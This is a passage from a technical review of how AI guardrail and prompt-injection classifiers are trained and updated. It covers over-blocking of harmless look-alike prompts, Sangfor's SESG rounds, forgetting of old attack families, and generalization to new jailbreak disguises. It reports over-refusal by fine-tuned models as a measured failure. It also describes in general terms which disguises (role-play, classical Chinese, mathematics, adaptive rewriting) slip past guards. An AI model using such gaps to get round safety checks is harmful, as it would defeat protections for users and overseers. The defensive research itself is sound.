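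In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how large this skew can get in prompt-injection detectors. Their most accurate detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary benign inputs but 31% of harmless prompts taken from public collections and touching on subjects such as security or system instructions. Most of these errors were confident. On a larger set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, one trained copy of the detector gave 63% a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Across five trained copies, no threshold kept the F1 score at 95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the prompts from public collections.

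A single word can have a similar effect. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 113 harmless prompts before and after removing words that are common in attacks. One commercial guard blocked 54% of the prompts before and 24% after. Another blocked 59% before and 48% after. A third blocked about 87% both times, so these words explain only some of the over-blocking. Li and colleagues attribute such shortcuts partly to a lack of benign training examples that resemble attacks.

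Surface-form skew in the training data can also make a classifier miss harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the public training set for guardrails, are labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that the answer is harmless.

### Hard attacks with and without harmless look-alikes

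In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of hard examples from the effect of leaving out benign ones. They trained language models to resist attacks, without a separate classifier. For each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts, they sampled 64 answers and measured difficulty as the share that three judge models labeled harmful.

They kept prompts on which the model sometimes failed and sometimes gave a safe answer, then fine-tuned the model on its own safe answers. They trained one version on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. For two more versions, they alternated the same attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised prompts, and on ordinary harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

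| Fine-tuned on | Attacks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Most of the damage came from training on attacks without benign examples, since random attacks did almost as much harm as the hardest ones. Difficulty mattered more once the training data included benign examples that looked like attacks. Training on the hardest attacks then reduced attack success by 2.8 percentage points more than training on random ones, but it also raised refusals of the benign look-alikes by 19 points. A smaller Llama model showed the same trade-off.

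Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of attacks, including easy ones, may help a model learn finer distinctions. Training on only the hardest attacks may also have simply made the model more cautious. Researchers could test this in a classifier by comparing versions trained on the hardest attacks and on the broader range at the same false positive rate, but these language models had no threshold to adjust.

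### How Sangfor builds a round of training

Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its 1.7-billion-parameter production guardrail mainly through SESG. Each round of updates responds to one new threat. Three language models from different developers write the training texts, half of which are harmful and half benign. The benign texts share the new disguise or topic of the harmful ones. When the threat is a new disguise, 20% to 30% of the benign texts must also be adversarial, meaning close to the line between harmless and harmful. When the threat is a new kind of harm, all of them must be.

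The deployed guardrail then sorts the roughly 4,000 texts into hard and easy ones. SESG keeps every hard text and adds a random sample of the easy ones:

$$\text{easy texts kept with label } y = \rho_y \times \text{hard texts with label } y$$

The rate $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label the guardrail classifies better and 0.25 for the other. In the gambling round, the guardrail had been letting most harmful requests through, so the harmful label got the lower rate. The reported totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful texts and 560 hard benign ones. SESG added about 380 easy harmful texts and 280 easy benign ones, bringing the total to 2,740.

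SESG trains a new guardrail from the base model on everything it has kept from all rounds so far, rather than continuing to train the deployed one. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result, and nothing from it remains in the next version.

A new version goes into production if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG writes new data, then passes the problem to staff after a second failure. In the remaining cases, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalizes misses more than false alarms. Two of the six rounds in the paper needed this stage, which raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play.

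This test sets no separate limit on false positives. The role-play test set contains 1,260 harmful and 643 benign prompts, so a guardrail that caught every attack could block a fifth of the benign prompts and still have an F1 score of 95.

### Results from v0 to v6

The table shows F1 scores for the original guardrail (v0) and the six versions that followed. Bold marks the first version trained on each threat.

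| Threat | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | **96.7** | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | **99.0** | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | **99.2** | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 60.0 | **98.6** | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | **98.4** | 97.9 |
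| Requests written as mathematics | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | **97.0** |

Each round fixed its target threat, and no score later fell by more than 1.5 points. Training on one threat usually helped little with later ones. On six general benchmarks, v6 scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than v0. Eight open guardrails with up to 9 billion parameters did worse than v6 on all six threats, which is unsurprising because they hadn't trained on Sangfor's data. The procedure also gave similar results with three other base models.

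Some of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and the six test sets come mainly from the company's own traffic. The paper also reports a check of each of the three disguises on attacks from published research. v6 scored 94.0 on classical Chinese, 97.1 on role-play and 92.4 on mathematics, which correspond to miss rates of about 11%, 6% and 14%. These sets contain no benign prompts, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100. The six threats were selected from 15 and exclude the one that SESG failed to close.

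### What happened without the easy examples

The SESG paper tests the choice of training data by repeating two rounds in which the old guardrail erred in opposite directions. The guardrail missed 57% of harmful requests in the gambling round and blocked 67% of benign prompts in the role-play round. The paper compares training on the full batch, on hard texts alone, on SESG's mix, and on a mix with the two rates for easy texts reversed.

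| Round and training data | New texts | Attacks caught | Benign blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling: full batch | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Gambling: hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Gambling: reversed rates | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Gambling: SESG's mix | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role-play: full batch | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Role-play: hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 as printed, about 93.6 recalculated |
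| Role-play: reversed rates | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Role-play: SESG's mix | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that dropping the easy texts lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points in both rounds. The gambling figures support this. For role-play, though, the printed F1 of 89.37 is the same as the share of attacks caught and doesn't fit the other figures. Calculating F1 from the two rates and the size of the test set gives about 93.6, so the drop was closer to 5 points.

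Training only on hard texts made the guardrail worse at telling harmful and benign prompts apart, so base-rate skew alone cannot explain these losses. The hard gambling texts were 73% harmful, which should have made the guardrail block more prompts of both kinds. It did block more benign prompts than the guardrail trained on the full batch, but it also caught fewer attacks. The hard role-play texts were mostly benign, and training on them also led the guardrail to block more benign prompts and catch fewer attacks.

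SESG's mix did about as well as the full batch with 31% to 44% fewer new texts. In the gambling round, the easy texts more likely helped by giving the guardrail clear examples of both harmful and benign text than by restoring the balance between labels, since the mix was still 69% harmful. Reversing the rates lowered performance by 4.6 points on gambling but only 1.2 on role-play. In the gambling round, the reversed mix had about 140 fewer easy benign texts than SESG's mix, and false alarms rose from 6 to 32 out of 399. That is a large effect for so few texts, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

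The comparison also lacks a random sample of the same size as SESG's mix. It supports including easy examples, but it doesn't show that keeping every hard text works better than choosing 2,740 of the 4,000 at random.

### Benign prompts in disguise

*DARWIN* tests the role of benign prompts in training more directly. In each round, its guard trains on 50 harmful and 450 benign prompts, half of each in their original wording and half disguised. The full version allowed 98.8% of the prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and 80.0% of those from JBB-Benign, a set of harmless requests used to test for over-blocking.

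When the experimenters left out the disguised benign prompts, these rates fell to 81.5% and 59.0%. Every disguised prompt left in the training data was harmful, so the guard could learn to treat a disguise as proof of harm. When they removed all benign examples from training, the rates fell to 58.2% and 25.0%. A guard trained only on harmful examples can fit them perfectly by blocking everything.

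Both versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one. *DARWIN* suggests this may reflect more conservative filtering. The comparison doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost pass rate. PIQA's questions aren't disguised or about dangerous subjects, so the over-blocking had spread well beyond prompts that look like attacks. Gupta and colleagues trained language models only on attacks, and those models also began to refuse ordinary prompts.

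### What the benign side has to include

Developers need to match every disguise in the failure pool with harmless requests in the same disguise, and every new kind of harm with harmless requests on the same subject, like the benign conversations that Sharma and colleagues added. The Qwen team also writes pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that its guard doesn't learn to react to the word "make".

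Such pairs can reduce the share of attacks a system stops. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested them on a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding benign pairs cut refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary from 33% to 4%, but refusals of the harmful prompts in the test pairs also fell, from 92% to 88%. Classifier developers should check whether this kind of loss remains after they reset the threshold.

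Harmless look-alikes written for training may not be enough to prevent false positives. When Shire and Kim added them to their training data, false positives almost disappeared on test prompts written in a similar way. They largely remained on prompts from public collections, and adding more look-alikes of the same kind didn't help. Nobody has tested whether training on prompts from such collections would remove the remaining false positives, but the result is a good reason to add false positives from real users to the training data once someone has checked their labels. SESG and DARWIN may have the same weakness because both use language models to write or disguise their benign examples.

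The mix also needs easy benign examples: ordinary requests, and harmless texts that resemble harmful ones but that the classifier already allows. The right proportion is unknown. Gupta and colleagues used one benign prompt per attack, DARWIN uses nine, and SESG's gambling round had fewer than one benign text for every two harmful ones. None of these studies varied the ratio while keeping everything else the same.

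Before deployment, developers should limit the false positive rate separately for ordinary traffic and for harmless prompts in each disguise, because an overall average can hide a serious failure. If plays make up 0.1% of benign traffic, blocking all of them adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall false positive rate.

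## Forgetting earlier attacks

A classifier that learns to catch new attacks can become worse at catching old ones. Attackers can retry old attacks with almost no effort, so developers need to know whether each update has made the classifier miss attacks it used to catch.

### Measuring forgetting

Let $D_k(t)$ be the share of test attacks from family $k$ that version $t$ of the classifier catches at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. Forgetting is the family's best earlier rate minus its present rate:

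$$F_k(t) = \max_{s<t} D_k(s) - D_k(t)$$

If three successive versions of a classifier catch 60%, 95% and 80% of role-play attacks, the third has forgotten 15 percentage points. Comparing each version with the best earlier one, not just the previous one, also reveals slow declines. A classifier that loses 3 points in each of five rounds has forgotten 15 points, but comparisons between consecutive versions show a drop of only 3.

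Chance can inflate the best earlier rate. Suppose ten versions each catch 90% of an attack family, and developers test each version on 100 fresh prompts. The best measured rate will average about 94%, so the next version will seem to have lost about 4 points through forgetting even if it also catches 90%. Using larger test sets or testing every version on the same prompts reduces this error.

A catch rate can also fall for reasons other than forgetting. Suppose a classifier caught 90% of role-play attacks in March but catches only 70% in September. Three tests can identify the cause. In each test, the developers set the threshold so that the false positive rate is the same as in March.

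| Cause | March prompts, current classifier | September attacks, current classifier | March prompts, new classifier trained on all families at once | Forgetting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the threshold | 90% | 90% | 90% | No |
| The attacks drifted | 90% | 70% | 90% | No |
| The families compete | 70% | 70% | 70% | No |
| Later training displaced earlier training | 70% | 70% | 90% | Yes |

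Fixing the false positive rate rules out a moved threshold, and keeping the test prompts the same rules out drift. But a developer can't use $F_k$ alone to tell forgetting from a lasting trade-off, in which one classifier can't detect two attack families equally well. In the earlier example, a specialist caught 95% of family A and a classifier trained on both families caught 80%. A developer who replaced the specialist with the joint classifier would measure 15 points of forgetting, but replaying more of family A would only shift the losses to family B. Fixing such a trade-off requires a larger model, more context or a second classifier.

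### Drift in JailbreaksOverTime

The decline that Piet and colleagues measured in *JailbreaksOverTime* is drift. They released the dataset in April 2025, but its 19,650 benign prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks date from February to December 2023. They drew on just 76 exploits for 3,000 of the jailbreaks.

The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month's data and then left unchanged rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Because its weights were fixed, in December it would still have caught the first month's attacks as well as it did at the start.

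Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels largely prevented this decline and worked as well as retraining with human labels. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because each retraining used all the data collected so far and each test used only new prompts. Old jailbreaks affected the result only if people were still using them. Some stayed in use because the simulated novices chose jailbreaks by total votes, so the detector can't have lost much of its ability to catch the popular ones. It might still have forgotten attacks that were no longer in use. An adaptive adversary could revive these, but Piet and colleagues' assumptions exclude such attackers.

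Self-training also required a good initial detector. A detector trained on one week of human labels and then retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

Piet and colleagues then tested two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, the weekly detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. Their separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also works with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. The monitor isn't trained on past attacks, so it can't forget them as new ones appear. On the main dataset, however, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, while the weekly detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

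### Why prioritization invites forgetting

A rule that follows current errors cuts training on an attack family as soon as the classifier masters it. In the earlier example with three families, family B had a 30% miss rate and received 25% of the attack examples under the proportional rule. If B's miss rate falls to 1% and the others stay the same, its share falls to about 1%, which in a round of 4,000 attack examples is a drop from 984 examples to 43.

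With so little training on B, the classifier may get worse at it again. B regains its share of the training only after the developers retest the classifier on B and find the new misses, and attackers may find them first.

One of Piet and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. To save computation, they retrained the detector only on the half of the data it was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, the catch rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. With only the least certain tenth of the data, it was 96.8%. Forgetting may explain part of this loss, but so may wrong labels, because the detector's own labels are most likely to be wrong where it is uncertain. The experiment also didn't include a detector retrained on a random half of the data, so we can't separate the effect of choosing uncertain examples from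 the effect of having less data.

Old attacks can lose their share even if the developers treat them all equally. Suppose that half of each update comes from the newest round and the other half is spread evenly over all earlier rounds. In round $t$, each earlier round then makes up

$$\frac{1}{2(t-1)}$$

of the update. That is 12.5% in round 5, about 2.6% in round 20 and 1% in round 51. With 4,000 attack examples per update, an earlier round contributes 500 examples in round 5 and about 105 in round 20, when the newest round contributes 2,000. A developer who updates the classifier weekly reaches round 20 in less than five months.

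A small share may be enough if the classifier needs only occasional training on an old family. It probably needs less if newer families are similar to the old one, since training on related attacks can partly substitute.

### Image classifiers that learn one attack after another

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting more directly in image classifiers. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, they trained a model against four kinds of attack in turn: small pixel changes with a limit on their total size, geometric distortions, small changes with a limit on each pixel, and shifts in color. The table shows how the model's accuracy on geometrically distorted images changed.

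| Attacks used in each update | After training on distortions | After the third attack | After the fourth attack | Forgetting (points) | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 50.6 | 3.1 |
| All known, in proportion to error | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| The worst known attack for each image | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Newest only, with a penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 35.7 | 4.2 |
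| All known, in proportion to error, with a penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Training only on the newest attack removed nearly all the protection against distortions. The model still classified 90.4% of unaltered images correctly, among the best results in the comparison, so testing it on ordinary images would not have revealed the loss. Checking only its average accuracy over the four attacks, which was 42.3%, would also have missed how few images it classified correctly under all four: 2.5%, compared with 29.4% for the model trained in proportion to error.

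The two methods that prioritized current errors among all known attacks forgot far less, so prioritization doesn't have to cause forgetting if developers keep measuring the error on every old family. However, the image models never mastered any of the attacks. If their final error rates had determined each attack's share of the training, even the attack the second model handled best would have received about 17%. A safety classifier can bring a family's miss rate close to zero, and the same rule would then almost remove that family from training.

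The penalty used by Dai and colleagues discourages the model from changing its output when an attack changes the image:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $h(x)$ is the model's output scores for image $x$, and $C(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of image $x_i$ that the attack allows. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's losses on two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do well on one and very badly on the other.

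However, each update applies the penalty only to the attacks it trains on. This may be why the model trained on the newest attack alone still had 35.7 points of forgetting. Developers of a safety classifier could penalize the difference between its scores for a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it, but they would still need examples of the old disguises.

Forgetting can also reverse without replay. After training on distortions alone, accuracy on the first attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. It then rose to 70.5% after training on the third attack, which, like the first, consists of small pixel changes. When a classifier seems robust to one attack family, the reason may be that the current training mix includes a related family.

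*Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) tested a sequence of attacks that all make small pixel changes within the same limit. A model trained on them one after another, with no protection against forgetting, still classified 68% to 73% of attacked images correctly at the end. Its main weakness was on unaltered images. It classified 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 81.9% for a version that replayed stored examples and kept its predictions close to its predecessor's. Training on the later attacks also gave the model practice on the earlier ones, but no practice on ordinary images. The closest equivalent in a safety classifier is over-blocking after training rounds with too few benign examples.

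### Retention tests on guard models

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) examines continual updates to a small guard based on GPT-2. Each update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The experiments used ten attack families, with 50 test prompts from each.

In the main retention test, the experimenters started from the original guard for each attack family, updated it on that family, and then tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful. The guard's F1 score stayed at about 85 out of 100, so a single update did little damage to ordinary performance. The test didn't measure whether learning a second family damages performance on the first, because each guard learned only one.

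In the same test, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave an F1 score of 80 and caught every test attack. *AdaptiveGuard* interprets the lower score as a loss of earlier knowledge. However, a guard that blocked all 954 prompts would also score 80. The updates contained only attacks, so updating all the weights probably taught the guard to block nearly everything, including harmless prompts. That would also explain why it caught every attack.

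In a further experiment, one guard trained on all ten families in sequence. It caught 100% of test attacks on average, or 98% when training on each family stopped early. But its score on each family comes from just after it trained on that family, so these figures measure learning rather than retention. Measuring retention would require retesting the final guard on all ten families, along with benign prompts to detect over-blocking.

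A cross-play matrix provides such a test by running every saved attacker against every saved guard. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a guard that checks the actions an AI agent proposes. The guard explains each rejection in a message that the attacker reads. Both the guard and the attacker are language models with fixed weights that learn by revising libraries of written instructions, so any forgetting must come from changes to those instructions.

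The attacker and the guard took turns updating, four times each, with the attacker going first. The matrix covers the 65 pairs of harmful and benign tasks used in training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful objectives that the attacker achieves within five attempts. Averaged over all attackers, it fell from 51.0% against the initial guard to 36.5% after one guard update and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, so the later updates made the guard neither better nor worse overall.

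Each new attacker still did better against the current guard, but only by one to three objectives. No attacker was best against every guard. The third attacker did best against the initial guard and the first two updates, the second attacker did best against the third update, and the fourth attacker did best against the fourth update.

The second attacker did better against the guard's third update than against its second, which suggests some forgetting. It succeeded 31.2% of the time against the second update. It must have succeeded at least 39.1% of the time against the third, because the fourth attacker reached that rate and did no better than the second. The rise of about 8 points is roughly five objectives in a single run, so it could be due to chance. The guards also differed slightly in how many benign tasks they let the agent complete, so the comparison doesn't hold over-blocking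 exactly fixed.

Man and colleagues deployed the second update instead of the latest version because it had the lowest average and worst-case attack success rates. They also chose training opponents from all saved versions to prevent cycling. On a separate set of tasks, the attack success rate was 31.1% with this method and 36.2% when they trained only against the latest opponent, based on one training run each. Developers can make the same comparison for any guard trained on an evolving attacker, such as the one in *DARWIN*.

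### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for each family | Less room for new attacks | The shares add up as the number of families grows |
| Replay store | Longer updates | It protects only what the stored examples represent |
| Retraining from the base model on everything | Training time that grows every round | It can delay an urgent fix |
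| Penalty on weight change | Extra computation | It makes new attacks harder to learn |
| Release gate on old families | A test set for every family | It detects forgetting but doesn't prevent it |

Setting a minimum share for each attack family keeps priority rules from dropping families the classifier already classifies well. If each of 19 old families gets at least 2% of the attack examples, together they take up at least 38%. With 50 families, the minimum shares would fill the whole update, and developers would have to enlarge the update, lower the minimum or merge similar families.

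A replay store holds a limited amount of old data, so developers must choose what to keep. Keeping only failures would leave out examples that the classifier now handles correctly but might later forget. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* instead keeps examples from the whole range of difficulty. Its method makes several slightly altered versions of each image, ranks the images by how much the model's predictions vary across those versions, and picks examples at regular intervals along the ranking. Developers should test for forgetting on prompts that aren't in the store, since the classifier may memorize the stored prompts and still fail on others from the same attack family.

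Retraining from the base model, as Sangfor does, trains the classifier on all attack families together. If every round adds the same amount of data, retraining after each of 20 rounds requires processing 210 rounds' worth in total. Updates that mix each new round with an equal amount of old data require about 40. Piet and colleagues warn that their own method of retraining on all past data could become too expensive over several years.

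Retraining from scratch can take less time than repeated updates. Dai and colleagues trained an image model from scratch in about 13 hours by picking a random attack for each batch, while their initial training and three updates took 27 hours in total. But each update took only about 3 hours, so updating can close a gap sooner when attackers are already exploiting it. The updated model had higher average accuracy on the dataset used in this comparison, but training from scratch did better on two others. Full retraining also doesn't protect performance on attack families the classifier has already mastered if a priority rule gives them almost no weight.

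Penalties on weight change keep the new classifier close to the old one. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i I_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the update, and $I_i$ estimates how important it was for earlier tasks. A large $\lambda$ protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones. If $\lambda$ is small, the classifier learns more easily and forgets more easily too.

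In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested a related penalty on guard models. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless instructions and answers. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. When the training included a penalty on changes to the internal activations that separate harmful from benign prompts, it refused 75%.

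These figures are weak evidence about whether guards forget attack families. The experimenters scored only 20 prompts, by searching for keywords, and they didn't train the guards on any new attacks. After the ordinary fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's average activations for harmful and benign prompts were identical, so the model seems to have broken down completely. The result is still a warning to developers who train a guard only on benign examples to correct false alarms.

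Another approach gives new attacks their own parameters. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) does this for images, with a system that chooses how to combine several specialized models. The older models can stay unchanged, but an attacker may be able to make the system choose the wrong ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that separate parameters are hard to use when a system must respond within a strict time limit. A classifier that screens every message has such a limit.

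Developers can combine a release gate with any of these remedies. Sangfor's gate, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, lets the F1 score on each earlier threat fall by up to 5 points from the deployed version. A guardrail could therefore lose 4 points on a threat in each of five rounds, pass every time, and end up 20 points worse. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier score on that threat would prevent this.

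The gate also needs enough test prompts. Suppose developers test 20 families with 100 fresh attack prompts each, and both the old and the new version catch 90% of every family. Almost nine times in ten, the measured catch rate for at least one family will drop by more than 5 points, and the gate will block a version that has forgotten nothing. With 1,000 prompts per family, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

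## Generalization to attack families left out of training

A release gate covers only the attack families developers already know about. Attackers also use disguises that appear in no test set, so it matters whether training on known attacks helps a classifier catch new ones. Many papers report results on "unseen" attacks, but their tests vary widely in difficulty.

### Four levels of unseen attack

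Suppose a classifier has trained on harmful requests hidden in scenes from plays. An attack can be new to it in four ways.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New request | The harmful request inside a known disguise | A play about a kind of fraud that no training play covered |
| New variant | The details of a known disguise | A radio drama instead of a stage play |
| New family | The way of disguising a request | A language that the training data barely covered |
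| New attacker | The search for attacks that work on this classifier | Someone who rewrites the request after every block |

Researchers can use a fixed set of prompts to test a classifier on new requests, variants and families. To test it against a new attacker, they need a person or program that queries the finished classifier and changes the attack in response. Such an attacker may succeed with a disguise from a family included in training, so a low miss rate on new families doesn't guarantee a low miss rate against adaptive attackers.

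Most developers start from an existing model, which may have been trained on an attack family that they left out of their own data.

### How a classifier overfits to its training attacks

A classifier overfits when it learns features of its training attacks that other attacks don't share. Suppose a simple classifier uses two features. The first, $d$, is 1 if the prompt is a scene from a play, and the second, $h$, is 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful:

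$$s = \sigma(w_d\, d + w_h\, h + b)$$

The training data contains harmful plays and ordinary harmless questions. Either feature, being a play or being harmful, separates the two perfectly, so the data doesn't show which one matters. If plays are easier to recognize than harm, training might produce $w_d = 5$, $w_h = 1.6$ and $b = -2$.

| Prompt | In training? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a play | Yes | 0.99 |
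| Ordinary harmless question | Yes | 0.12 |
| Harmless play | No | 0.95 |
| Harmful request in a new disguise | No | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier makes no errors on its training data, but it blocks harmless plays and misses attacks from the new family. Adding more harmful plays to the training data would barely help, because the classifier already scores them at 0.99, which leaves almost no error to correct. Adding harmless plays would help, as described earlier, and so would adding harmful requests in plain words, because they contain the harm without the disguise.

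This remedy assumes that the classifier can detect the request inside a disguise it has never seen. Some disguises surround the request but leave it readable, while others hide it. For example, if the request is in a language the classifier can't read, training the classifier to look for requests won't help it find this one. Generalization should therefore be easier to new families that leave the request readable.

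A classifier is more likely to overfit when the attacks it trains on lack variety. If developers write 4,000 attacks using 20 strategies, they have 4,000 examples of harmful requests but only 20 ways of disguising them. The number of strategies matters more for predicting whether the classifier will catch an attack that uses a new strategy. An attacker that keeps using one tactic, as OpenAI's often did, provides even less variety. A classifier can also learn the writing habits of the language model that produced the attacks.

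Earlier research on images found a similar problem, called robust overfitting. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that longer training against small pixel changes kept improving accuracy on attacked training images while accuracy on attacked test images fell. Stopping training at the best point worked about as well as more elaborate training methods. The type of attack was the same in training and testing, so a model can overfit even if attackers don't change their methods. Developers of a safety classifier can watch for this by keeping some failures out of training, and can stop when the miss rate on those failures no longer falls.

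Robustness also transferred poorly between types of attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reported that image models trained against one type of change were often vulnerable to others. Models trained against several types at once were less robust to each type than models trained against that type alone. Text classifiers may behave differently, because many disguises carry the same harmful request, and a classifier could detect that request across them.

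### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Anthropic's practice of generating many variants of each new jailbreak and training on them comes from *Rapid Response*, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2024.

The best method fine-tuned an input classifier on the generated attacks. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered versions that the developers had not observed. Refusals of harmless prompts rose modestly.

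The altered versions test generalization to new variants, but not to new families. The classifier gave substantial protection against these variants, though much less than against the original strategies. The results also depended on the amount of generated data and the quality of the model that wrote it. The training data was based on current failures, and variation around each failure helped determine how well the training generalized.

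### How DARWIN trains its guard

*DARWIN*, released in July 2026 by researchers at Zhejiang University and other institutions, is the most direct test of whether targeting current failures helps with new attack families. The researchers train a separate safety classifier, starting from an existing guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Each of the 20 training rounds continues from the previous version.

In each round, an attacker disguises plain harmful and harmless prompts. It tries up to 20 disguises per prompt on the current guard and stops when the guard misclassifies one. That disguised prompt goes into the training data, or the last attempt does if none succeeds. Another language model removes disguised prompts whose task or correct label has changed. The labels come from the original prompts, so the guard's mistakes don't become training labels.

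The guard then minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \lambda_{\text{raw}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version, $y$ is the label they share and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The experimenters set $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ to 1, which gives both versions equal weight. In the example with plays, the original harmful prompts would force the classifier to give more weight to the request itself.

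The 20 rounds of training use only 10,000 examples, 500 of which are disguised attacks. At 32 examples per update, this amounts to about 320 weight updates, so much of the finished guard's ability must come from Qwen3Guard.

The attacker starts with 50 strategies and ends with 200. New ones come from public sources or from altering and combining old ones. To be added, a new strategy must differ enough from those already in the pool and succeed at least 80% of the time against a small language model. The attacker uses the guard's verdicts only after this test, when it chooses, combines and revises strategies.

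### What the comparisons separate

*DARWIN* compares the full method with four alternatives. Average recall is the true positive rate averaged over nine public benchmarks. The last column gives the share of attacks from held-out families that the final guard labels safe.

| Source of the training attacks | Average recall | Attack success, held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Static training data | 89.6% | Not tested |
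| Fixed pool of 50 strategies | 90.3% | 49% |
| Fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% | Not tested |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% | 38% |
| Growing pool with feedback (full method) | 95.0% | 26% |

With strategy pools that stayed fixed during training, recall was 2.2 percentage points higher with 200 strategies than with 50. Feedback from the current guard helped more. The full method's recall was 3.3 points higher than that of a growing pool without this feedback, which reduced misses by about 40%.

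Growing the pool did not clearly help by itself. The growing pool without feedback did slightly worse than the fixed pool of 200, perhaps because its guard trained on fewer strategies in the early rounds.

On held-out families, the growing pool's more varied attacks reduced attack success by 11 points compared with the fixed pool of 50, and feedback reduced it by another 12. There is no result for the fixed pool of 200, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point reduction required a growing pool.

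Besides finding current failures, feedback may make attacks more varied than those produced without it, because the attacker revises a disguise that doesn't work or adds another on top. Some of the 12 points could therefore also come from variety.

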